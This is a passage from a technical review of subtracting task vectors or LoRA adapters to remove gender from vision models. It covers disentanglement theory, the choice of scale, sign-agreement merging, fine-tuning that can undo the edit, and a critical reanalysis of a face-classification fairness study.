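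| Model | ViT-B/32, targets | ViT-B/32, ImageNet | ViT-L/14, targets | ViT-L/14, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.4 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 75.5 |
| Ordinary negation | 24.0 | 60.7 | 18.0 | 72.5 |
| Same vectors, linearised model | 14.8 | 60.3 | 12.1 | 71.8 |
| Vectors trained on the linearised model | 10.9 | 60.8 | 7.9 | 72.5 |

The linearised models forgot more, with about the same drop in ImageNet accuracy. However, with the ordinary task vectors, they were much worse than ordinary CLIP at the individual tasks, so fine-tuning in CLIP is clearly not a small linear adjustment. The first-order account is right about the direction of the effect but unreliable about its size. Linearising the face model might make subtraction more effective, but the developer would then also have to train and run the linearised model, which takes more compute.

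### Weight disentanglement and shared inputs

For negation to be selective, it has to change the model's behaviour on one task and leave the others alone. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues call the property that allows this *weight disentanglement*. Take two tasks with task vectors Δθ₁ and Δθ₂, and let D₁ and D₂ be the sets of inputs that belong to each, with no input in both. The model is disentangled if, over some range of scales a₁ and a₂, the output of

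f(x; θ0 + a₁Δθ₁ + a₂Δθ₂)

equals

- f(x; θ0 + a₁Δθ₁) when x is in D₁,
- f(x; θ0 + a₂Δθ₂) when x is in D₂,
- f(x; θ0) when x is in neither.

Negation is the case where a₁ = −λ and a₂ = 0. To measure how closely CLIP satisfies the property, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues counted how often adding one task's vector changed predictions on the other task's pictures. Predictions rarely changed when both scales were small but changed more often once the scales exceeded 1, which is a good reason to keep λ at or below 1. The property seems to come from pre-training. ViT-B/32 models fine-tuned from random weights averaged 48.5% accuracy on their separate tasks, but adding the eight task vectors together gave only 5.5%, about the same as an untrained model.

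The requirement that no input belongs to both tasks is easy to meet in the CLIP experiments, where the tasks use different kinds of images, such as satellite images and handwritten digits. Faces don't meet it, because every face has both a gender and an age, so D₁ and D₂ are the same set of photographs. The definition would then require the output to equal both f(x; θ0 + a₁Δθ₁) and f(x; θ0 + a₂Δθ₂) for all scales in the range. Setting a₁ to zero makes both equal to f(x; θ0), so a model could satisfy the definition on faces only if neither vector changed any output.

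One could weaken the condition by looking at two different outputs for the same photograph, a gender score and an age score. The gender component would have to change the first and leave the second alone:

Δθ · ∇s_gender(x) ≠ 0 and Δθ · ∇s_age(x) = 0

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that disentanglement follows, to first order, if the model uses separate internal features for separate tasks. They add that this condition rarely holds in practice. When two tasks share a feature, as gender and age very probably do in a face model, the dot product is generally not zero and the guarantee fails.

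Liu and colleagues suggest looking for weight matrices whose columns are nearly perpendicular to each other, and they find this in CLIP. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two random directions in 768 dimensions are usually within about four degrees of perpendicular. They also propose a training penalty that makes the columns of the weight update perpendicular, which improved several forms of task arithmetic in their experiments.

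In *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025) point out that a linearised model need not be disentangled, because its task vectors can still affect arbitrary inputs. They fine-tune only the weights to which the model's outputs are least sensitive. Their theory again assumes that the tasks have separate inputs. The age task uses every face, so their condition, applied literally, would forbid the gender component from having any first-order effect on any face.

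*Unmerge* (2026) learns the vector to subtract directly, so that the remaining model behaves like one trained only on the data to keep. This suits deleting records, but removing gender has no such target model, because nobody can collect genderless faces to train one on.

Even the weakened condition is an odd goal for fairness. If subtraction left every age score unchanged, any bias in those scores would remain. A useful edit has to change the age scores, but only where they depend on gender. The theory of disentanglement describes models that can lose one skill without damage to another. It offers little guidance on changing how one skill relies on another, which is the aim of the face study.

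### What theory says about correlated tasks

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, allow tasks to overlap and prove when negation works, based on how the tasks are related. Their model is a transformer with one layer and one attention head. Each input is a set of tokens, and each task has a pattern μ. The label is +1 if μ appears more often than its opposite −μ, and −1 if less often. Other tokens don't affect the label. Training uses the hinge loss, a standard loss for two-way classification. The proof requires a wide enough network and large enough batches.

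The relation between two tasks is then a single number, α = μ₁ · μ₂. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if α = 0, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. The edited model is

θ0 + Δθ₁ + cΔθ₂

where task 1 is to be kept and task 2 forgotten. A negative c means subtraction, so c corresponds to −λ. Negation succeeds if the loss on task 1 stays small, growing at most in proportion to the size of c, while the loss on task 2 stays above a fixed level. The proof covers these cases:

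| Relation | α | Values of c for which forgetting provably succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0 | Zero or any negative value, though the loss on task 1 may grow with its size |
| Contradictory | Negative | Negative values, from close to zero up to a size of order 1/α² |
| Aligned | Positive, but not close to 1 | From zero up to a small positive value |

The range for aligned tasks contains no negative values, so the theorem gives no guarantee for subtraction when the tasks are aligned. The reasoning is that both tasks then benefit from a positive c, so whatever damages one tends to damage the other, though the theorem does not prove that subtraction must fail.

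The table includes zero because the analysis starts from random weights. A model trained only on task 1 has not learned an unrelated task 2, so leaving it unchanged already counts as forgetting task 2. This limits how well the theorem applies to a pre-trained face model, which may have been able to distinguish men from women before fine-tuning.

Li and colleagues checked the pattern on coloured handwritten digits, using a small vision transformer that classified each digit as odd or even. In the data for the task to keep, 95% of odd digits were red and 95% of even digits were green. In the data for the task to forget, the colours were unrelated to the answer, followed nearly the same rule, or followed the opposite one. They tried values of c from −1 to 2 in steps of 0.2 and chose the one with the largest difference between the two accuracies.

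| Relation | Measured correlation | Best c | Accuracy on kept task | Accuracy on task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.16 | −0.6 | 95.0% | 50.3% |
| Aligned | 0.89 | 0 | 95.2% | 90.5% |
| Contradictory | −0.85 | −1.0 | 94.2% | 5.0% |

For aligned tasks, the best choice was not to subtract at all. For contradictory tasks, subtraction pushed accuracy on the sensitive attribute far below chance, which leaves the attribute recoverable. If a model is right 5% of the time on a question with two answers, reversing its answers makes it right 95% of the time. Accuracy ended near chance only for irrelevant tasks.

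If men in a face dataset tend to be older than women, and "man" and "over 40" are the positive labels, then gender and age are aligned tasks. Making "woman" the positive label instead makes them contradictory. Li and colleagues keep the output layer fixed, so in their model this switch reverses the task vector and moves the problem from the worst case to a favourable one. In the face study the gender head is trainable, so the switch reverses the head and leaves the adapter's gradients unchanged. The distinction between aligned and contradictory tasks therefore has no clear counterpart in the face study. But there too, the further α is from zero, the harder it is to change one task without affecting the other.

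The theory is most encouraging when the sensitive attribute is uncorrelated with the attribute being predicted, which is also when removal is least needed. If gender and age group are unrelated in the training data, an age classifier gains little from using gender, and any bias has to come from somewhere else, such as pre-training or poorer images of one group.

A second experiment by Li and colleagues gives an idea of the side effects when the model really does contain the knowledge. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, on the first two *Harry Potter* books and *Pride and Prejudice* together. Then they subtracted a task vector for the first *Harry Potter* book alone, and measured how far the model's text still overlapped with each original. At full scale the overlap fell by these amounts:

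| Book | Measured correlation with the first book | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First *Harry Potter* book | – | 37% | 36% |
| Second *Harry Potter* book | 0.50 | 35% | 24% |
| *Pride and Prejudice* | 0.24 | 15% | 14% |

With full fine-tuning, performance on the sequel fell almost as much as on the target. With the LoRA adapter, it fell less, and the model forgot the target nearly as well. This is mildly encouraging for the face study, though it is only one comparison on one model. Li and colleagues also prove that, in their simplified setting, a rank-1 version of the vector works about as well as the full vector. They attribute this to each task having only one pattern. Gender in photographs has many visible cues, so a rank-1 version would probably capture only part of it.

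### Choosing λ on validation data

Forgetting experiments usually follow the first work on negation and take the largest λ that preserves 95% of accuracy on a control task. Zhang and colleagues likewise choose λ between 0 and 1 on a validation set of examples held out from training. The 95% rule works only if a larger λ means more forgetting and the control task detects the damage. Neither is safe to assume for an attribute component. In the constructed example, gender was easier to read at λ = 2 than at λ = 0, and accuracy on ImageNet is a poor measure of whether the model can still judge ages.

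A sounder procedure puts each candidate scale through everything that will happen to the final model:

1. Set a minimum for utility before looking at any results, for example a loss of at most one percentage point in age accuracy compared with λ = 0.
2. For each of λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, subtract the component, then train the new head and adapter for the real task.
3. On the validation set, measure utility, the fairness gap that matters for the application, and leakage with a newly trained probe.
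4. Among the scales that meet the minimum, take the one with the smallest fairness gap.
5. Evaluate that model once, on people who appear in neither the training data nor the validation set.

With three random seeds for each scale, this comes to 15 short training runs. Including λ = 0 matters because it is sometimes the best choice, as it was for the aligned digits. Subtracting a random adapter of the same size also helps, because if that narrows the gap just as much, the improvement has nothing to do with gender.

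The runs should differ only in λ, with the same gender component, data split, training length, learning rates, seeds and score threshold for predicting "over 40". A model that predicts "over 40" for nobody has a demographic parity difference of zero, and a damaged model can look fairer simply because it makes fewer positive predictions. If the threshold also varies, an editor can't tell whether the subtraction or the threshold changed that difference.

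The validation set also has to be large enough. If it has 200 men and 200 women who really are over 40, and the model finds about 85% of each, the standard error of the true-positive-rate gap is about 0.036. Comparing scales on the same photographs reduces the noise somewhat, but if the gap is 0.02 smaller at one scale than at the next, the difference may well be due to chance. Trying more scales makes it more likely that the chosen one looked best by chance, so the last step uses new people.

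A very fine grid of λ values is probably unnecessary. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) uses negation to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make an image classifier give an attacker's chosen answer. Moving λ by up to 10% from its best value barely changed how often the trigger worked and only slightly affected ordinary accuracy. This suggests that small errors near a good value of λ matter little, but it doesn't show that a good value exists for a sensitive attribute.

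As for the upper end of the range, *Task Vector Bases* gives a theoretical reason for caution. For scales between 0 and 1, it bounds the extra loss on a control task by

L · C · (3/2 + ε)

where L measures how sharply that task's loss curves, C is a limit on the squared length of the task vectors, and ε measures how far the vectors overlap. Even with no overlap the bound is 1.5 · L · C, so the guarantee is worth something only if the vectors are short. Because that length differs between components, anyone reporting a scale should also report the size of λBA relative to W0.

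In the two-party arrangement, neither side has all the labels that this procedure needs. A developer working alone can only use the old rule of choosing the largest λ that keeps performance on the real task acceptable. To do better, the parties need a shared validation set in addition to the shared test set.

### Keeping only the changes that training runs agree on

λ is chosen after the component is trained, but the component depends on the details of that training. *NegMerge* varied those details for CLIP ViT-B/32 and found that accuracy on the forgotten task after negation differed by up to 15 percentage points. The usual response is to train many candidates, try about 20 scales for each, and keep the best combination. With 30 candidates, that means 600 evaluations.

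*NegMerge* combines the candidates instead. For every weight it checks whether all n task vectors have the same sign. If they do, it takes their average, and if they don't, it sets the change to zero:

Δθ_merged = (1/n) Σ Δθ_k ⊙ m

where the sum runs over the n task vectors, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and m holds 1 for weights on which the signs agree and 0 elsewhere. Suppose three runs change one weight by 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04, and another by 0.03, −0.01 and 0.02. The merged vector has 0.03 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The idea is that changes due to the task should recur in every run, while changes due to the training settings should vary. The editor then searches for λ only once, with about 20 evaluations.

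In the main experiment the researchers trained 30 models per task, varying how strongly they distorted the training images. They used the same eight targets as the earlier work and again kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The average accuracies on the targets, in per cent, were:

| Vector subtracted | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1 | 55.5 | 65.2 |
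| Best single candidate | 23.6 | 20.6 | 19.2 |
| Average of all candidates | 22.5 | 21.5 | 18.1 |
| *NegMerge* | 20.8 | 19.2 | 17.3 |

The improvement over the best single candidate is between one and three points, and plain averaging accounts for part of this improvement in two of the three models. Another test, on a set of car models, isolated the effect of the signs. Subtracting only the changes with consistent signs lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 27.4%, and subtracting only those with conflicting signs lowered it to 40.2%. The consistent changes matter more, but the conflicting ones are evidently not just noise.

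The merged vector changes only 5% to 10% of the weights, partly because the researchers froze CLIP's attention layers during fine-tuning, and frozen weights count as unchanged. LoRA adapters usually go on the attention layers, so the CLIP results don't show how well the signs would agree in the face study.

With adapters, an editor has to compare signs in the products BA, not in B and A separately. After the editor zeroes the conflicting entries, the result generally no longer has rank 4 and can't be stored as two thin matrices, so the officer would have to send up to 96 times as many numbers for each adapted matrix in ViT-Base. Comparing signs across only the three seeds of the face study would also filter out rather little. If signs were random, three runs would agree on the sign of a quarter of all weights, and five runs on a sixteenth.

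*CATA* (2026) applies a similar idea to a series of removals, where each new request adds another task vector. Averaging the vectors left the forgetting incomplete, and some of the removed knowledge came back. Suppressing the conflicting parts of the vectors fixed this but slightly weakened the model's other abilities. An organisation that wants to remove both gender and race from the same model might have the same problem.

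Agreement between runs helps guard against chance effects of training, which would benefit an officer who has to pick settings without seeing the developer's data. But it can't separate gender from the general face features that the component probably also contains, because every run learns those features from the same portraits, and the signs of the corresponding weight changes are likely to agree too.

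## Fine-tuning for the real task, and the direct test on face images

Subtraction leaves the developer with a slightly altered image model that can't yet predict anything. The third step adds a new LoRA adapter and a new classification head, then trains both on photographs labelled for the real task, such as age group. All other weights stay frozen, including the ones that the subtraction changed. With φ₁ for the gender adapter, Kamalaruban and colleagues choose the new adapter φ₂ and the new head w₂ to minimise

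L(φ₂, w₂) = CE(θ0 − λφ₁ + φ₂, w₂) + λ_norm · R(φ₂)

This is the loss from the gender training, with age labels instead of gender labels. It has no term that discourages the use of gender, so any protection has to come from the subtraction and last through five passes over the task data.

### How the new adapter can undo the subtraction

The new adapter has the same rank as the gender adapter and modifies the same matrices, so each matrix becomes W0 − λB₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Training could therefore arrive at B₂ = λB₁ and A₂ = A₁, which would cancel the subtraction and restore W0. For example, suppose the gender adapter has a column B₁ with entries 2 and 1 and a row A₁ with entries 0.3 and −0.1. If the developer subtracts it at λ = 0.5, a new adapter with column entries 1 and 0.5 and the same row restores the original matrix exactly. Freezing the subtracted component doesn't prevent this, because the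 new adapter can cancel its effect without changing it.

The norm penalty R doesn't prevent it either. At λ = 1, the cancelling adapter is a copy of the gender adapter, which was trained with the same penalty, so its penalty is no larger.

Exact cancellation is an extreme case, partly because a rank-4 adapter that uses all four of its directions to restore W0 has none left for learning about age. Doing both in full generally takes rank 8. But partial restoration may be enough to make gender recoverable again. In the constructed two-feature example, a new head could recover gender at almost every scale without an adapter.

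Whether training moves in this direction depends on the gradient. Adding back a small fraction ε of the gender component Δθ changes the age loss by about

ε Δθ · ∇L_age(θ0 − λΔθ)

If this is negative, restoring some of the component lowers the age loss, so training will tend to restore it. One likely cause is that the gender component includes general face features that the age task needs. Subtracting the component would damage those features, and repairing them would move the weights back along a direction that also carries gender.

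The other cause is correlation between gender and the task labels. In the invented counts used earlier, half of the men and 30% of the women were over 40. Without any information about a face, a model's best prediction would be a 40% chance of being over 40 for everyone, with an average loss of 0.673. Using only the person's gender would lower the loss to 0.652. This small gain matters mostly for faces whose age is otherwise hard to judge.

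Baldness gives a much larger gain. Roughly 2% of the faces in CelebA are labeled "bald", and nearly all of them are men. The face study samples bald and non-bald faces equally during training, so about half the training photographs show someone bald. Knowing only gender then lowers the loss from 0.69 to about 0.42, compared with a drop from 0.11 to 0.09 without balancing. Balancing, a standard remedy for rare labels, therefore increases the incentive to use gender more than tenfold in this case.

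Researchers have seen this kind of recovery in some experiments on other kinds of unlearning. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026), researchers erased a concept from networks that had learned logical clauses, then fine-tuned them on unrelated clauses. The erased concept could come back, and nearly all of the weight change ran parallel to the direction of the original erasure, meaning the fine-tuning had mostly reversed the edit. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where a class removed by unlearning can return after a little more training while accuracy on the other classes barely changes. Updating the classification head can be enough to restore the class, and the third step always trains a new head.

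### Whether early debiasing survives fine-tuning

Most of the direct evidence comes from language models. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) debiased the language model RoBERTa before fine-tuning it on two tasks. The tasks were predicting which of 28 occupations a person had from an online biography with the pronouns removed, and flagging toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. Their debiasing method estimates which directions in the model's word features vary with gender, then subtracts each word's component along those directions, multiplied by a scale. The standard scale is 1, and they tried scales up to 50.

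The debiasing weakened the model's own association between pronouns and occupations, as intended, but had almost no effect on the classifiers trained afterwards. Surgeons whose biographies had used "he" were still 1.3 times as likely to be classified correctly as those whose biographies had used "she". Across occupations, these gaps without debiasing had a correlation of 0.96 with the gaps with debiasing at a scale of 50.

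Bias in the fine-tuning data explained much more than bias in the original model. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's true-positive rates was 6.5% higher. Reducing the original model's bias by as much as debiasing did for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. However, when Steed and colleagues resampled the biographies to balance the pronouns within each occupation, the gaps between women's and men's rates hardly changed.

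Later studies of language models mostly agree. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) ran similar tests on BERT, a related model, and found that bias after fine-tuning changed little, whatever the researchers did to the model beforehand. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) fine-tuned several models to judge sentiment in Bengali text. Some fine-tuning datasets always produced a bias towards the same gender, religion or nationality, regardless of the pre-trained model.

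There is some contrary evidence. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) first trains a model on one task with an objective that reduces bias, then replaces the head and fine-tunes on another task without that objective. Steed and colleagues accept that an intermediate step of this kind can reduce bias in later tasks. The important difference from subtraction is that the model learns to do a real task while relying less on the attribute, whereas the subtracted gender component is learned without a real task.

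*GRADIEND* (2025), which debiases a model by editing its weights, is closer to the present case because it compares editing before fine-tuning with editing after it. The task was to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. When fine-tuning came after the edit, GPT-2 lost the debiasing effect, but DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, kept it. The comparison is not very informative for most of the other models because fine-tuning alone had already reduced their measured bias and the edit added little. Editing after fine-tuning preserves the effect but sometimes slightly lowers task performance.

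*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its researchers computed weight changes that debias the base versions of the language models Llama and Mistral, then added them to versions already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The changes still worked well. The paper infers that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased, but the experiment doesn't test whether fine-tuning would undo the edit, because the models were edited after instruction tuning and not trained again.

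There is much less evidence for image models. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a review, cites only one study of how bias carries over from pre-training to later tasks in computer vision. Another study, *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (2023), found that fine-tuning data can overwrite bias from pre-training. It suggests that an earlier study found more persistent bias because the researchers had frozen some layers. The face study falls somewhere in between, since most weights are frozen but an adapter can change how the model processes an image. If fine-tuning can overwrite a bias from pre-training, it can presumably overwrite a debiasing edit too.

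### The experiment on faces

Kamalaruban and colleagues tested the full procedure on nine tasks, always with gender as the sensitive attribute. One was the age task on UTK-Face. The other eight used CelebA and asked whether a person was smiling, bald, wearing a hat, wearing eyeglasses, black-haired, blond, young or "attractive", as the dataset's labels put it. They split each dataset at random into 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, used rank-4 adapters throughout, and averaged every result over three random seeds. They compared four methods:

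- Ordinary fine-tuning trains an adapter and head for the task on the original ViT-Base and ignores gender.
- Subtraction removes the gender adapter first, as described above.
- Adversarial training alternates between two adapters. A gradient reversal layer flips the sign of the gender head's gradient, so that one adapter learns to make gender harder to predict while the other learns the real task. The final model contains both, and the two parties have to exchange adapters in every round.
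- The orthogonality loss never adds the gender adapter to the model or subtracts it. The adapter serves only in a penalty, intended to keep the task adapter's directions perpendicular to those of the gender adapter.

The next table compares ordinary fine-tuning with subtraction. The ± figures give the variation over the three seeds.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, subtraction | Parity difference, ordinary | Parity difference, subtraction | True-positive-rate gap, ordinary | True-positive-rate gap, subtraction |
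|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 (UTK-Face) | 0.897 | 0.891 | 0.204 | 0.209 | 0.070 ± 0.006 | 0.086 ± 0.010 |
| Bald | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.086 | 0.084 | 0.433 ± 0.181 | 0.429 ± 0.003 |
| Smiling | 0.930 | 0.929 | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.042 ± 0.003 | 0.048 ± 0.002 |
| Wearing a hat | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.066 | 0.064 | 0.028 ± 0.006 | 0.009 ± 0.007 |
| Black hair | 0.890 | 0.889 | 0.133 | 0.129 | 0.011 ± 0.005 | 0.008 ± 0.002 |
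| Eyeglasses | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.106 | 0.103 | 0.005 ± 0.002 | 0.007 ± 0.000 |
| Young | 0.866 | 0.867 | 0.303 | 0.311 | 0.145 ± 0.007 | 0.151 ± 0.003 |
| Attractive | 0.829 | 0.826 | 0.469 | 0.469 | 0.264 ± 0.012 | 0.258 ± 0.004 |
| Blond hair | 0.937 | 0.938 | 0.274 | 0.268 | 0.167 ± 0.015 | 0.216 ± 0.001 |

Subtraction narrowed the true-positive-rate gap on four tasks and widened it on five. On average, the gap grew by 0.005. The demographic parity difference changed by at most 0.008. That measure was unlikely to improve much, because men and women in these datasets differ in how often they are bald, blond or over 40.

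On the age task, every measure got slightly worse after subtraction. The study's gaps and ratios between the groups imply that the model found about 85% of the over-40s in the worse-served gender before subtraction and 83% after. This is weak evidence of harm, since the test set has only around 900 people over 40 and the gap has a standard error of roughly 0.02. The small loss of accuracy doesn't depend on the threshold for predicting "over 40", since the AUC of the age scores, which takes every threshold into account, also fell, from 0.964 to 0.958.

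The largest change is a decline on blond hair. The model found about 80% of blond men after ordinary fine-tuning and 75% after subtraction. *ExMap* (2024), a study of shortcuts in image classifiers, lists 1,749 pictures of blond men in CelebA, so a 15% test set should contain about 260. The model therefore missed about 15 more of them after subtraction. This change is several times larger than the variation between seeds. The edit might have damaged some of the features used to recognise hair colour, making the model rely more on the common pattern, in which 94% of blond people are women, according to *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019).

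Subtraction did best on hats, where the gap fell from 0.028 to 0.009, but the model also found 96.8% of hats overall instead of 97.4%. Since women make up about 30% of the people wearing hats, these figures imply that the rate for the better-served gender fell by one or two percentage points, whichever gender that was. At least part of the narrowing therefore came from doing worse on one group. With nine tasks and seven fairness differences for each, a few favourable results are also likely by chance.

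In their conclusion, Kamalaruban and colleagues credit subtraction and adversarial training with "moderate improvements", but their figures support the abstract, where they write that subtraction offers "no clear benefit".

### The gap in detecting baldness

With ordinary fine-tuning, the baldness task has by far the largest true-positive-rate gap, at 0.433. The orthogonality loss cut it to 0.017, the study's most striking result, while subtraction left it almost unchanged at 0.429. However, the test set probably contains few bald women, so these estimates may be unreliable.

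The study doesn't give the number of bald women in the test set, but its other figures allow an estimate. The test set has about 30,400 faces, of which about 17,700 are women. After adversarial training, the model labelled about 300 women (1.7%) as bald, and about 1% of those labels were correct, which makes about three bald women. The same calculation for the orthogonality loss gives about three. This estimate fits the table of CelebA attributes in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, where the share of women among bald people rounds to zero.

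With so few cases, the gap can take only a few values. The model found 50% of the bald women after subtraction and all of them with the orthogonality loss, a difference of one or two photographs. (Half of three is not a whole number, so the true count may be two or four, or may vary between random splits.) The gap after subtraction varied by only 0.003 between seeds, but that figure reflects only the effect of repeating the training and is little guide to how the model would treat other bald women. The variation of 0.181 under ordinary fine-tuning is a better indication of how unstable the measure is.

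The "bald" labels are also unreliable. *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) rechecked 500 photographs that CelebA labels as bald and found 43% of the labels wrong, so some of the three women may well not be bald.

The orthogonality loss did raise the share of all bald people found from 94.0% to 98.3%, which is nearly 30 more people out of roughly 680, almost all of them men. This gain in utility doesn't depend on these few women, but it is also almost no evidence about fairness to women.

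### Adversarial training and the orthogonality loss

These are the results for the two other methods:

| Task | Accuracy, adversarial | Accuracy, orthogonality | Parity difference, adversarial | Parity difference, orthogonality | True-positive-rate gap, adversarial | True-positive-rate gap, orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 (UTK-Face) | 0.872 | 0.899 | 0.181 | 0.207 | 0.057 | 0.076 |
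| Bald | 0.950 | 0.986 | 0.128 | 0.085 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| Smiling | 0.901 | 0.932 | 0.116 | 0.145 | 0.032 | 0.042 |
| Wearing a hat | 0.972 | 0.986 | 0.066 | 0.065 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Black hair | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.108 | 0.130 | 0.033 | 0.012 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.110 | 0.106 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| Young | 0.735 | 0.870 | 0.361 | 0.305 | 0.269 | 0.145 |
| Attractive | 0.740 | 0.831 | 0.402 | 0.465 | 0.265 | 0.248 |
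| Blond hair | 0.914 | 0.939 | 0.224 | 0.272 | 0.157 | 0.158 |

Adversarial training was the only method to lower the parity difference noticeably, for example from 0.274 to 0.224 on blond hair. It also lowered accuracy on every task. On "young", accuracy fell from 0.866 to 0.735 and both fairness gaps grew. On baldness, it nearly closed the true-positive-rate gap by classifying far more people as bald, and only 30% of its positive predictions were correct, compared with 58% for ordinary fine-tuning.

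The orthogonality loss matched or slightly beat ordinary fine-tuning in accuracy on all nine tasks. Its effect on fairness was small outside the baldness task, although Kamalaruban and colleagues say that it consistently reduces bias. On the other eight tasks, it reduced the true-positive-rate gap by at most 0.016, for hats and "attractive", and increased it by 0.006 for age. The parity differences were almost the same as with ordinary fine-tuning. The orthogonality loss did clearly better than subtraction on blond hair, mainly because subtraction made the gap worse on that task.

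### The identity matrix in the orthogonality penalty

There is also some doubt about what the orthogonality loss did. In the notation used here, the penalty in the paper is

R_orth = Σ ( ‖B₂ᵀB₁ − I‖² + ‖A₂A₁ᵀ − I‖² )

where B₁ and A₁ belong to the fixed gender adapter, B₂ and A₂ to the task adapter, and I is the identity matrix. If the two adapters are perpendicular, B₂ᵀB₁ is zero and the first term equals 4 at rank 4. If the task adapter instead copies a gender adapter whose columns have length one and are perpendicular to each other, B₂ᵀB₁ equals I and the term is zero. As printed, the formula penalises perpendicular adapters and rewards copying.

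The paper cites a method from *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which trains a language model on a series of tasks, with a new adapter for each, and uses a penalty to stop later tasks from interfering with earlier ones. The penalty adds up the squared entries of the overlap between the new adapter and each old one, with no identity matrix, so it is zero when the adapters are perpendicular. It applies to only one of the two matrices, called B here and A in their paper. On a standard set of five text classification tasks, average accuracy was 75.8% with the penalty, compared with 66.4% when new adapters were added without it.

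This is most likely a misprint. The norm penalty on the same pages does need an identity matrix, and someone could easily have copied it from there. The paper's notation is imprecise elsewhere too. For example, matrices with the shapes it gives for LoRA cannot be multiplied together as written. But the paper doesn't link to any code that would confirm the misprint.

If the researchers actually used the formula, the best method in the study pushed the task adapter towards the gender adapter, which is close to the opposite of subtraction. That would readily explain its good accuracy, because the gender adapter carries general face features learned from additional labelled photographs. The fairness results would be harder to account for, although there is little to explain once the bald women are excluded.

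Without the identity matrix, the penalty could help when combined with subtraction. When B₂ᵀB₁ is zero, the columns of B₂A₂ are perpendicular to those of B₁A₁, so the new adapter cannot cancel any part of the subtracted component in that matrix. The adapter could still restore gender through other directions, and so could the new head. Kamalaruban and colleagues suggest combining the orthogonality loss with adversarial training in future work, but they did not try it with subtraction.

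### Why the cause of the failure is unclear

Subtraction didn't help in this study, but we can't tell which step failed, partly because we don't know the scale of the subtraction. Kamalaruban and colleagues describe λ as a setting that controls the extent of unlearning, but they don't give its value or results for a range of values. They also don't say whether the subtraction included the constant by which LoRA software multiplies BA, which would normally be 2 with their settings.

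They also did not test how well a classifier could predict gender after the subtraction, or after the fine-tuning that followed. At least four explanations are therefore possible:

1. The gender adapter contained little of the model's ability to recognise gender, because ViT-Base already had most of it.
2. The scale was too small to matter, or happened to fall where gender remained easy to read.
3. Subtraction did hide gender, and the new adapter and head recovered it.
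4. Gender stayed hidden, but the gaps had other causes, such as wrong labels or too few examples of one group.

The two sets of results are similar, which somewhat favours the first two explanations. An edit that seriously disrupted the model's features should have lowered accuracy on faces by more than 0.6 percentage points, unless fine-tuning repaired nearly all of the damage. Probing for gender before and after the third step would distinguish between most of these explanations, and training only a head on the edited model would show how much of any recovery came from the new adapter. Neither experiment would take much compute.

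### Follow-up work

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. *Fairness-Aware Low-Rank Representation Fine-Tuning*, listed on the website of the ICML machine learning conference, looks like another version of the same study, and probably a later one because it tests an additional method. It uses the same base model, the same separation between task labels and gender labels, and much of the same wording. Its abstract describes subtraction more bluntly, as a method that "proves ineffective for classification tasks". It again favours the orthogonality method, along with a new one based on entropy maximisation, which usually means training a model so that a gender classifier's predictions become as uncertain as possible. But it also reports that the fairness-aware methods do worse on some measures, such as the ratio of false-positive rates between groups. The abstract doesn't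 give the orthogonality penalty, so it doesn't resolve the question of the identity matrix.

The closest result from another group looks much more favourable, but it concerns a different method. Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal (2025), in *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning*, studied gender bias in detecting smiles on CelebA and reported improvements in demographic parity of up to 97%. One of the methods they compared was a rank-4 LoRA adapter on ResNet-18, an older type of image model. They trained the adapter to do well on one part of the data and badly on a part they had identified as biased:

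minimise L(D_r) − βL(D_f)

Here D_r is the data to retain, D_f is the biased data to forget, and β is 1.

This requires smile and gender labels for the same photographs, which the two-party arrangement rules out. The adapter learns about smiles and gender together, after the model has learned the task, and there is no further fine-tuning that could undo it. The starting bias was also unusually strong. Aylapuram and colleagues describe a training set with about 60,000 smiling women and 10,000 smiling men, whereas women make up about 65% of the smiling faces in CelebA as a whole.

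## Testing whether the attribute can still be read from the model

In the face experiments, Kamalaruban and colleagues measured only the task predictions and trained no probe on the edited features, so their fairness results don't show whether subtraction removed any information about gender. No one appears to have probed a model after subtracting an attribute component, or after negating a task vector to remove other kinds of knowledge. The results below come from other removal methods, and they are more useful for designing an audit of subtraction than for predicting its outcome.

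### Why the old head is a poor test

A compliance officer could miss remaining gender information by using the easiest check, which is to run the original gender head on the edited model. In the earlier two-feature example, subtraction reversed the sign of the gender signal in one feature. The original head then did no better than chance, but a new head still recovered gender perfectly.

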